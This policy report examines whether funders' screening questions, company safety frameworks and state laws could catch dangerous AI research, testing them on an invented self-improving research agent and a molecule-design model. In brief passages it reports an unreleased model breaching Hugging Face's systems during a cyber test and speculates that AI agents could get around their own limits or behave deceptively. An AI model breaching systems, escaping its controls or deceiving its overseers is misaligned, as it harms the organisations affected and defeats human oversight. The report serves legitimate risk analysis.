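NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes a review for national security risks with three branches. Applicants report their appointments and funding. In the first two branches, staff in the agency's research security office look for any that are worrying or that researchers failed to disclose. In the third, an NSF team of five or six people, including program staff and subject experts, judges whether the research itself raises "potential foreseeable national security concerns."

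The third branch is about what a project could make possible, so it is closer to a question about capabilities than anything on the EU's form. In *Getting to ‘Yes’*, Zhang (2024) reports that NSF's research security chief, Rebecca Keiser, gave the example of a quantum computer able to break standard encryption. She said that some cases like this are obvious, but that the uses of early-stage research, which is most of what NSF funds, are often less tangible.

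Keiser wanted the review to end in safeguards rather than refusals, partly because rejected researchers might look for money elsewhere. NSF could tell a team about its concerns, get the team to give up funding from a suspect organisation, or require more frequent reports. If the reports showed the work moving into a sensitive area, NSF might consult defense officials about whether the project belonged with them. Moving a project to the military would not remove the danger from an AI system that would be hard for anyone to control.

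NSF began in fiscal year 2025 with quantum research, which it reviewed for security after the ordinary merit review. It planned to extend the process to other key technologies, and in late 2024 Keiser named AI as one possibility. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* shows that TRUST was operating in 2026. The university tells its researchers that NSF "may" look at national security in critical and emerging technologies but doesn't name the technologies, so it is unclear whether the third branch now covers AI proposals.

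NSF has since become stricter about foreign partners. In a letter dated July 8, 2026, it announced a forthcoming policy that would bar senior researchers on its grants from collaborating with organisations on several government lists, according to the University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026). Applicants and their institutions will have to certify that they comply. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which summarises a report in *Science*, describes the policy as abandoning NSF's attempt to balance risks and benefits.

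It is much easier for an official to check a collaborator's name against a list than to judge what an unfinished AI system will do. But the list does not help with a dangerous project whose staff are all American.

### What AI safety funders ask

In their published descriptions, foundations that pay for AI safety research focus mainly on whether a project fits their aims and whether the applicant can carry it out, even though these foundations seem the most likely to ask about dangerous capabilities.

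Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, accepts short expressions of interest in AI governance from anyone, but the proposals must be relevant to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It also has a program that helps train people and build organisations in the field. Rose and Bergal summarise that program's application form, which asks about the applicant, the project or organisation, and the activities that need money. Their summary is too brief to show whether applicants also have to discuss possible harm.

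The Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017, no longer has a current question set. Its managers explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they are stepping back, and that they chose to close the fund because donors had trusted them personally to spend the money as intended. EA Funds, which hosted the fund, launched a replacement in August 2026. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund's grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000, and most aim to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

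EA Funds wants this money to be "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". The launch announcement does not describe a separate check on whether a safety project could make AI more dangerous, although the staff may well consider this when they read applications. They plan to publish quarterly reports on what they fund and why, so outsiders will be able to look for such projects after they are funded.

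The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds similar work through the Alignment Project, which supports research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AISI, 2025) refers applicants to an application pack for most of the rules. The document is from a summer 2025 funding call, and it is unclear whether the institute is using the same questions in 2026.

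A funder that pays only for safety research has already screened out projects with openly dangerous aims, but a well-meant project can still make AI systems more capable in dangerous ways.

### The Hendrycks and Mazeika sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a set of questions about existential risk, or x-risk, from AI. The paper defines x-risk as a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who are AI researchers, intended the questions for people writing safety papers rather than for funders.

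Their main idea is that safety research can have "capabilities externalities", side effects that make AI systems more capable in general. For example, a team that wants a model to score better on a safety test could find a method that improves only that score, or it could build a smarter model that does better on everything. The smarter model looks just as good on the test, but its overall effect on safety is unclear. It may make fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal.

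Making models more truthful is an example. A truthful model needs accuracy, well-calibrated confidence and honesty about its beliefs. AI developers ordinarily pursue accuracy anyway, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. They also warn about training models on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models.

The sheet has 15 questions, here shortened and reworded:

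1. How is the work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI?
2. Which hazards, weak points or types of failure does it reduce directly?
3. Which contributing factors, such as an organisation's safety culture, does it improve?
4. In what future situation could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life, or otherwise do great good?
5. Are the results fragile, for instance because nobody has tested them on leading models?
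6. Is it implausible that a practical system could ever do this task much better than people?
7. Does the method depend heavily on people being reliable or on features they build by hand?
8. Does it come at a large cost in intelligence, other abilities or economic value?
9. How does it improve safety more than general capabilities?
10. How might it speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
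11. Does it make progress on tasks that ordinary capabilities researchers work on?
12. Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, doing research or recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves repeatedly)?
13. Does people's general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well they do the task?
14. Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other advances in AI?
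15. What else about the work and existential risk is uncertain or needs explaining?

Questions 5 to 8 and 11 to 14 are checkboxes, and a tick generally counts against the work. Some of these test whether a safety method would ever be useful. For example, a method that makes a product much worse is unlikely to survive competition between companies unless regulations require it. The tenth question requires authors to argue against their own project, much as Matheny wanted program managers at IARPA to do.

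Asking early matters partly because some failures would be permanent. Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope, a formula meant to show that the factors interact, not to calculate a number. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk limitless. They also measure reliability in "nines", where a success probability of *p* gives −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines. By this measure, a screening process that caught 90% of dangerous projects would have one nine, and one that caught 99% would have two and let through a tenth as many.

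They also cite an estimate that about 75% of the decisions critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The estimate is from a 1984 report on military aircraft, so the exact figure may not apply to AI.

### Objections to separating safety from capabilities

One objection is that researchers need more capable systems to study some long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can study many neglected problems with existing systems, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities. This is a good argument about how safety researchers should spend their time, but it also implies that a team that holds back may not delay the advances much.

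Another argument is that a well-intentioned organisation should build powerful AI before less careful competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it very doubtful that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and even if someone could, the money might reduce risk more if it went to safety research. A further worry is that safety work could give companies false confidence and lead them to release systems sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that the field should guard against this, but in 2022 they saw a more immediate problem in companies that had no safety research team.

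The distinction is easiest to apply when researchers can measure both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot image-recognition models' accuracy against their ability to detect anomalies, or inputs unlike their training data. More accurate models tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy. A team can therefore use such a plot to show that its work improved safety more than ordinary progress would have. But the plot requires a finished model, so applicants could only predict the result.

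### How the sheet works in practice

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers, including at least two of their own. The answers to the tenth question are more specific than most of the statements that AI conferences collected. One of the papers introduced 25 text-based adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. The team had sped up text generation in a widely used software library so that the experiments would finish in a reasonable time, and Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge on the sheet that this contributes to general capabilities.

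The sheet also shows how authors can persuade themselves that a warning doesn't apply. They left the box for general goals empty because the speed-up was a small part of the project and other tools already did something similar. That may be right, but nobody independent checked it. Another example, for a method that finds hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, lists the risk that reliable detection might lead armed forces to trust AI more and so encourage its use in weapons.

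Hendrycks and Mazeika chose these papers as examples of work that reduces risk, and filled in the sheets after the research was finished. The examples therefore show that the questions can reveal side effects, but not whether a team would change or abandon a project because of them.

The sheet would need changes before funders could use it for screening. Nobody reviews the answers, and they have no consequences. Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that no single answer settles whether a paper helps. The list under question 12 includes classification, efficiency and helpfulness, so most AI projects would have to tick it. If a tick meant closer review, the false alarm rate would be very high.

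The larger problem is that general capabilities differ from dangerous ones. A tool like Stanford's toxicity predictor adds little to general intelligence. Its developers could leave most of the boxes empty, and they would mention the danger of misuse only if they thought of it while answering the open questions.

The sheet works better for the agent that automates AI research. The list under question 12 includes both "researching" and "recursive self-improvement", so the project's main purpose counts as a warning sign. The same team could answer the EU's form truthfully without mentioning that purpose.

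### Could a funder use a trigger list for AI?

Biologists have argued for two decades about which experiments should get closer review. For AI, the US government's main advice on listing sensitive research areas comes from a broader debate about research security. Congress asked NSF for a list of research areas that could affect national security, and NSF consulted JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) recommended against keeping a comprehensive list, because two projects in the same sub-field can carry very different risks.

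JASON suggested that NSF instead judge each project by how close its applications are to practical use and by the "direct and predictable" effect on national security if it succeeds. Reviewers would assume that the work succeeds, as they do with Matheny's questions. Closeness to practical use is a less reliable guide in AI, because a university can put a trained model online the day it is finished. JASON itself notes that the distance between academic research and its application is shrinking. Its advice also covered only military uses, so it did not have to address systems that are dangerous to their own developers.

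JASON wanted the lead researcher and a program officer to identify sensitive projects before expert reviewers saw the proposals, whereas NSF's pilot identified them after merit review. Checking after merit review leaves fewer proposals to examine. Keiser told the National Academies that her office was "very nervous" about judging every NSF proposal case by case, since more than 43,000 arrive each year. A funder that receives that many proposals needs a quick way to choose which ones to read closely.

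Applicants can usually estimate how much computing power they will use, because they must budget for it, and a funder can check the estimate against the bill. Some laws already set thresholds this way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Training runs of this size cost millions of dollars, so hardly any university grant would reach either threshold. A specialised protein-design model can need far less computing, and a team can build a research agent by adding software to a model that a company has already trained. A lower threshold would catch more of these projects, but it would also catch many harmless ones and go out of date as developers learned to get the same ability from less computing.

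**Type of capability.** A funder could list abilities that call for closer review, such as designing pathogens, breaking into computers or improving other AI systems. Applicants know before they start whether they are aiming for one of these, but they may not know whether it will emerge as a side effect, because models can develop unexpected abilities as they become more competent. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science adviser, told Keiser that applicants would probably write their proposals to avoid setting off NSF's security process. For example, a team could describe its agent as "a productivity tool for laboratories". Reviewers would be more likely to notice a listed ability if the funder asked what the system would be able to do as well as what it was for.

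**Autonomy.** Applicants can say in advance whether an agent will be able to use the internet, run its own code or spend money, and whether a person has to approve each step. The European Defence Fund, a separate EU programme, already asks which functions of an AI-enabled weapon are automated. Its rules prohibit developing lethal weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. In civilian research, answers about autonomy would help funders screen the agent but not the protein model, which can be dangerous without doing anything on its own. The answers also describe only the planned system, and once a model is public, someone else can connect it to the internet and run it unsupervised.

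Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to find out whether it is dangerous, and AI companies' safety frameworks rely heavily on such tests. But when a funder is deciding on a grant, the new model doesn't exist yet. The funder could ask for test results from the model the team plans to start with, which would show how close that model already is to a dangerous ability but not how much closer the project will bring it. Or the funder could pay in stages and set a score at which the team has to stop and report. A limit like this can fail if it relies on the grantee to report its own results, as the EcoHealth grant showed, so the funder would need someone else to run the tests.

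## Could such screening catch dangerous AI capability research?

One way to find out is to apply each question set to two proposals. Both are invented here, and the results are the author's own analysis, not the verdict of any funder or board.

The first comes from a university computer science group that wants $500,000 over two years to build a research agent. The group will start with an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run. It will add software that lets the model read papers, propose new training methods, test them on rented computers and keep the ones that work. In the second year the agent will use its best methods to improve the model it runs on. The group will publish all its code.

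The second comes from a biochemistry group at the same university, which wants the same sum to train a model on public databases. The model will design proteins and other biological molecules that have a chosen effect on human cells, and it will predict which designs are toxic so that drug developers can discard them. The group will not make any of the molecules, and it will put the finished model online.

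In this hypothetical test, both groups describe their plans honestly, use existing data and have no foreign partners. The test is easier than real screening because of these conditions and because the author already knew what was dangerous about each project.

### The research agent

A program manager proposing an AI agent that runs experiments to improve its own model could give good answers to all of Heilmeier's questions. The manager could say that success would make AI research faster and cheaper, and that the main risk is that the agent's experiments find nothing useful. The final "exam" might measure how much the agent improved its model, so a steeper improvement would make the project look better. A reviewer could work out the danger from these answers, but the manager would have presented the self-improvement only as a benefit.

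The questions IARPA added would make the manager think about theft. A rival country could copy the published code at once, so little of the advantage of being first would last. Secrecy is the obvious remedy for leaks, but it wouldn't make the agent any easier to control. The request for red-team exercises could help more if the manager thought to test whether the agent can get around its own limits, as well as what an enemy could do with it.

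An IRB would find no human subjects. The 2026 biology policy would not apply either, because this isn't life-science research.

The Stanford Ethics and Society Review's form might bring out the problem. In the first year, Bernstein and colleagues report, applicants had to consider what happens when "a company outside of your control decides to replicate it". A thoughtful applicant could reply that a company might run the agent with a thousand times more computing power and let it change anything. But the current form's example of harm from a successful project is teachers losing their jobs, so an honest applicant might write about junior researchers losing theirs. The panel could add the missing risk, although loss of control is not among the risks that people commonly raise in the review.

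Only the sheet by Hendrycks and Mazeika would reliably flag the agent, because it includes a question about general goals. But nobody reviews the answers, so the group could tick the box and continue the research.

### The molecule model

Heilmeier's questions would do no better here. Success means new medicines, and the risk is that the designs don't work.

IARPA's additions fit this project much better than they fit the agent. The manager would have to estimate how long a well-funded terrorist group would take to turn the technology into a weapon, assuming the group already has it, which is realistic because the model will be online. A short estimate would lead to the question about design features, and the team might then decide to keep the model on its own servers and check what users ask for.

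Stanford's form lists dual use as a common risk, so the applicants would probably mention poisons. The panel would probably ask for more than a warning to users, as it did with the toxicity-prediction project.

The two sets of federal rules would let the project through, because it has no human subjects and the biology policy mostly excludes purely computational work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* also explains. The policy's planned review body might also be poorly equipped for such a case. The U.S. Government names more than a dozen fields the body's members should come from, including cybersecurity and ethics but not AI, although the body can add other fields.

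The group would tick the box for general goals on the Hendrycks and Mazeika sheet because its model generates things, but a group whose model generates music would tick it too. The request that applicants name one way their work could bring existential risks closer is more promising, since it would reveal the danger if they thought of engineered pandemics and saw their model as a step towards one.

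| Question set | Research agent | Molecule model | Who answers | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilmeier's questions | No flag; the danger appears as a benefit | No flag, unless the manager reads "risks" broadly | Would-be program manager | A discussion of whether it can work |
| IARPA's additions | Partial flag: regret if someone copies it | Flag: time a terrorist group would need | Program manager | Red-team exercises, design changes, perhaps secrecy |
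| IRB | No flag | No flag | Researcher | A finding that there are no human subjects |
| 2026 biology policy | Does not apply | No flag: purely computational | Lead researcher; the university certifies the answer | Ordinary review, with a chance of a later audit |
| Stanford's form | Possible flag: what happens outside the lab | Flag: dual use | Applicants; professors then comment | Agreed safeguards before the institute pays |
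| Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet | Flag: research and self-improvement | Possible flag: a way to bring existential risks closer | Researchers | Nothing, because nobody reviews the answers |

No real applicant would face all six question sets in the table. Only two of them, the IRB rules and the biology policy, have legal force, and neither flags either project. The useful questions come from one agency under a former director, one university institute and one academic paper.

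The molecule model is easier to catch because it does harm only if someone misuses it. IARPA and Stanford both ask who might misuse a technology, and it is easy to imagine someone using the model to poison people. The agent could do harm without anyone misusing it, and only the academic paper has a question about that kind of harm.

### Research that never reaches a funder

The strongest reason to doubt that funders could catch dangerous AI research is that they don't pay for most of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities made five together, and universities made one on their own. The count comes from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models that advance the state of the art, are historically significant or attract many citations. The list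 may therefore leave out small specialized models like the one the biochemists want to build.

The difference in money is even larger. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance compiled in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The White House requested $2.8 billion, less than a 250th as much, for AI research at the participating federal agencies for fiscal year 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The two figures measure different things, because the companies' total includes data centers that mainly serve customers.

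AI developers' computing bills are a closer comparison, although they too include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for the year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

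Even the increase in public funding that a national commission recommended in 2021 would not have closed the gap. The commission called for the US government to increase its spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion by fiscal year 2026, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. That would still have been less than OpenAI's computing bill, and actual spending was about $3.3 billion in 2025.

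Much of what companies do is research that outsiders never see. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating training data and similar work. The estimate covers one company in one year, so it may not apply to other companies or years.

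A company engineer who wants to build the research agent needs a manager's approval and a share of the company's chips. The engineer doesn't write a grant proposal, and usually no one outside the company reviews the plan. Outsiders also have trouble checking the work later, because developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 models on the 2025 list.

### Reviewers who ask nothing relevant

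Even if a proposal reaches a public funder, the applicant might not mention its possible harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that applicants could use the sections on impact to describe harm, but have little incentive to do so, because funders word their criteria in terms of public benefit and the needs of society. An applicant who adds a paragraph about poisons gives the funder a reason for refusal that competitors have withheld.

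This matters more now that the US government is paying for projects like the molecule model. It has pledged $5 billion for AI in science, to be spent on research awards, specialized datasets and facilities, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The money supports the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to promote American dominance in AI. The mission's priorities include biotechnology, according to Nextgov. The molecule group could therefore be working in a field the government favors, while the federal policy on dangerous biology does not cover its work.

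A proposed rule, which thousands of scientists have criticized, would also have political appointees instead of peer reviewers decide which proposals get federal money. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the change is necessary because fewer applicants propose groundbreaking ideas. An appointee could in principle stop a dangerous project that reviewers had liked. But both test proposals are bold, and looking for bolder ideas would not by itself make anyone ask about harm.

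Stanford HAI does ask screening questions, but its 2026 seed grants of up to $75,000 would pay for only part of either project. The grants still matter, because a team that starts with a model someone else has already trained can do a lot with $75,000. Stanford HAI especially wanted proposals on AI for discovery this year, and both groups fit that description.

### Questions nobody can answer yet

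Even a reviewer who asks the right question may ask it too early. OpenAI's experience with hacking shows how much a developer can know in advance.

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tracks dangerous abilities. The company says its models were then well short of critical abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. By mid-August 2026 it had tested an upcoming system called Astra and concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", a danger it had named years earlier. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below critical.

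If a funder had asked OpenAI in 2023 whether its research could produce a model that was dangerously good at hacking, an honest answer would have been "yes, eventually". That was true of every company training ever larger models, so the answer would not have helped the funder choose between them. The funder needed to know which model would reach that level and when. That information came from testing a system that already existed, and even then OpenAI could say only that it could not rule out that the system had reached that level.

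Parts that look harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. In another incident, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model was taking part in an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes (the sealed environments in which it runs models), network access and permissions. A reviewer would probably have approved a proposal for such a test, because careful developers run tests. The research agent similarly combines a public model, ordinary software and rented computers, and a reviewer who checked each part separately would find nothing to object to.

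This is a good argument against asking only for predictions, but a weaker one against asking applicants what they will do. Although the computer science group can't predict how good its agent will become, it can say which tests it will run, how often, who else will see the results and what score would make it stop. OpenAI could have answered all of those questions about hacking in 2023.

### What funders can still control

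Companies' dominance limits what funders can be expected to catch, but funders still have some influence. University researchers often can't afford the computing they need. A public body that gives out time on large computers can question them before they start, and they can't easily get that time elsewhere. Defense agencies pay for AI projects that have no commercial market yet. At an agency like DARPA, a single conversation with a program manager can change the work of every team in a program. Foundations are small by comparison, but they pay for much of the research on AI safety, some of which makes systems more capable as a side effect.

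These funders also have the most influence over the kind of project that is easiest to recognize. A specialized model for designing molecules can be cheap to train, so a university can build one with a grant, and a reviewer can see from its purpose what could go wrong. The same is true of some work on computer security. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend research on detecting threats but not on automated penetration testers, which are programs that break into systems to find their weaknesses. A reviewer could apply that distinction after reading the first page of a proposal. By contrast, the most powerful version of the research agent is likely to come from a company.

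Funders can also repeat their questions during a project. The natural time to ask the molecule group is just before it puts the model online, when it can test what the model does and can still keep it private. For the research agent, funders can ask at least twice, before it gets access to the internet and before it starts changing the model it runs on. If the funder holds back the second year's money until someone independent has seen the test results, the group has a reason to take the question seriously. The biology policy's continuing checks and Heilmeier's mid-term exams are precedents.

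Screening by research funders would not affect projects that companies fund themselves. The nearest thing to screening for those projects is what the companies do internally.

### Company frameworks as screening

The largest AI developers have written their own rules about dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works like a trigger list with two levels. If a model reaches the lower level, High, the company will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the higher level, Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI's leaders oversees the process and recommends safeguards.

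These rules address both test proposals more directly than most funders' questions do. Their biology and chemistry rules would cover the molecule model, and their AI self-improvement rules would cover the research agent. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the High level is also supposed to trigger protection against models that behave unpredictably or deceptively when staff use them heavily for internal research. The research agent could behave this way.

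But OpenAI applies its levels to a model that it is training or has trained, whereas a funder reads a proposal before anyone has built anything. OpenAI's staff can therefore run tests to answer questions that can't be answered from a proposal. However, the dangerous system may already exist before anyone has to decide about it, and a thief or the model itself could cause harm in the meantime.

The people who answer the screening questions and the people who check the answers mostly work for the same company, which has spent billions on the model. In July 2026, Fortune reported that some outside experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections for internal use. They could not easily check this from outside the company.

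Anthropic allows slightly more outside scrutiny. According to the company, its staff write risk reports, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, has had the power to request an outside review of these reports and to approve or reject the reviewers. This arrangement is closer to the independent body in the biology policy than to an ordinary internal committee, although the reports cover risks from systems the company already has or is developing.

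Companies can also rewrite their own rules. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it released a substantially different version, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Applicants can't edit a public funder's rules, and the funder doesn't have to worry about losing customers if it refuses a project.

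Still, these internal rules have coincided with at least one pause. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. It also began to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No funder is publicly known to have done anything comparable to an AI project. The pause followed both the test results for Astra and an embarrassing break-in, so it is hard to know whether the framework alone would have caused it.

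### What the state laws add

Some of these voluntary promises have become legal duties. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarizes the two American laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, about what Anthropic spends on computing in 15 minutes.

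A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further by requiring an independent audit of large frontier developers every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). It is the first state law to require such audits.

These laws require a company to explain how it looks for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds one. That resembles a question set, but the company describes its procedures as a whole, and none of the three states appears to require permission before a company trains a particular model. Companies file incident reports after something has gone wrong. The Illinois audits come closest to outside review, though an auditor can find that a company followed its framework even if the framework is inadequate.

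The laws seem to have led companies to write more down. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. It remains free to change those extra practices.

The two systems leave a gap. A university group answers to its funder, and a very large developer answers to the states. A start-up that uses private investors' money to build the research agent on someone else's model would probably answer to neither.

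### Would refusal only move the work elsewhere?

Many researchers think refusing a grant is pointless because someone else will do the work. The argument is strongest for the research agent. Companies with thousands of times more computing power have strong reasons to build one, so turning down a $500,000 university project would hardly change when such agents arrive. Refusal might even make things worse if the group moved to a company and stopped publishing, or went to a funder that asked no screening questions.

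But the argument overlooks that copying a discovery is much cheaper than making it. If most of a developer's spending goes on finding out what works, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. The university group plans to publish everything, so a public funder would be paying for a discovery that people with far fewer resources could then copy. The funder should therefore care less about whether the agent would exist anyway than about whether working code would be free to download. It could fund the research and limit what the group releases.

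Refusal could matter more for the molecule model, because fewer companies may want to build that tool and give it away. A delay of a few years is useful if somebody uses the time to build defenses. One possible defense is to check orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker would need to make many of the designs. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make such checks mandatory. These checks avoid the displacement problem, because a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order no matter who paid for the model behind it.

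In biology, the U.S. Government treats its refusal to fund dangerous gain-of-function research as a first step. It encourages a worldwide end to such research, whoever funds it, and plans for a working group to consider rules for private research. These steps could eventually stop the research, at least in the United States. There is no sign yet that other countries or private funders have followed.

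## Do structured questions improve judgment, and what would make them work better?

Research funders appear to have published no controlled test of whether their questions help identify dangerous projects. Other fields have tested similar tools on thousands of cases with countable outcomes. The best-known example is a surgical checklist that seemed to halve deaths in one study and made no clear difference in a much larger one.

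### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm who the patient is and which part of the body they are operating on, introduce themselves by name and discuss what could go wrong.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

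The Canadian province of Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist by making them report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after the change at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have helped a little, but it almost certainly didn't halve deaths.

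One explanation is that the eight hospitals introduced the checklist more carefully. Each had a local leader, support from management, training materials and a visit from the researchers. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals also ran some kind of educational program, but the province did not require formal team training. After June 2010 its hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, though staff may only have ticked the boxes. When a Dutch hospital made a checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for 39% of operations.

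The patient safety researcher Lucian Leape favors this explanation. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he argues that the checklist is meant to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which is hard where people are used to deferring to the surgeon.

Another explanation is that the 2009 study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Hospitals that volunteer for safety research may also be unusually good at improving, and journals are more likely to publish successes.

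*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019) is a debate between researchers from the two studies. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande pointed out that the Ontario study had measured results soon after the change and included many outpatient procedures, which patients rarely die from. They also cited a program in South Carolina, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% at the hospitals that completed it. David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that deaths had not fallen across the state as a whole, and that hospitals able to finish a demanding program differ from the rest in many ways.

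By then researchers had published only one randomized trial, at two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. It left out patients whose surgical teams had not followed the checklist, which could have made the checklist look more effective than it was. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three analyses that pooled earlier studies. All three favored the checklist, but the paper rated confidence in them "critically low".

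The surgical checklist probably helps when a team uses it properly, but less than the first study suggested. This is only weak support for using question sets to screen research, because the checklist reminds surgical teams to do things they already know they should do, such as giving antibiotics and counting the sponges. A reviewer reading a proposal for a new kind of AI system has to notice a danger that may not be on any list. Surgeons also find out within 30 days whether a patient has died, but the harm from a research project could take decades to appear. The finding that applies best to research screening is that near-perfect completion rates do not show that anyone thought about the questions.

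### Structured and unstructured judgment

Hiring is closer to what funders do, because an interviewer also has to predict how someone will perform from limited information. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers in a set way. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimate a correlation of 0.42 between structured interview scores and later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews (0 would mean no predictive value and 1 perfect prediction). The results vary a lot between workplaces, and in roughly one in ten, structured interviews would do no better than the average unstructured one.

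Predictions of crime show a similar pattern. Psychologists and probation officers can use their overall impression to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, or they can score a fixed list of risk factors. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies that compared the two methods directly, with a total of 45,673 judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending more accurately.

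But more accurate predictions do not necessarily prevent harm. In an earlier review, Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson found that professionals often did not use the tools to decide how to manage the risk, and that there was too little evidence to conclude that the tools reduced violence. Results seemed better where agencies trained their staff and gave them guidelines for acting on the scores. A funder's question set could fail in the same way if reviewers identified a danger correctly and nobody changed the project.

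These studies support asking every applicant the same specific questions, but funders lack the outcome data that made the tools in those studies accurate. Employers can see which hires did well, and criminologists can see who was reconvicted, so both can keep the questions that predict the outcome and drop the others. Funders know of too few disasters to do this, so they have to reason about which questions to ask. If a structured list omits loss of control over AI, reviewers could agree more often because they all overlook that risk.

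### How far reviewers agree

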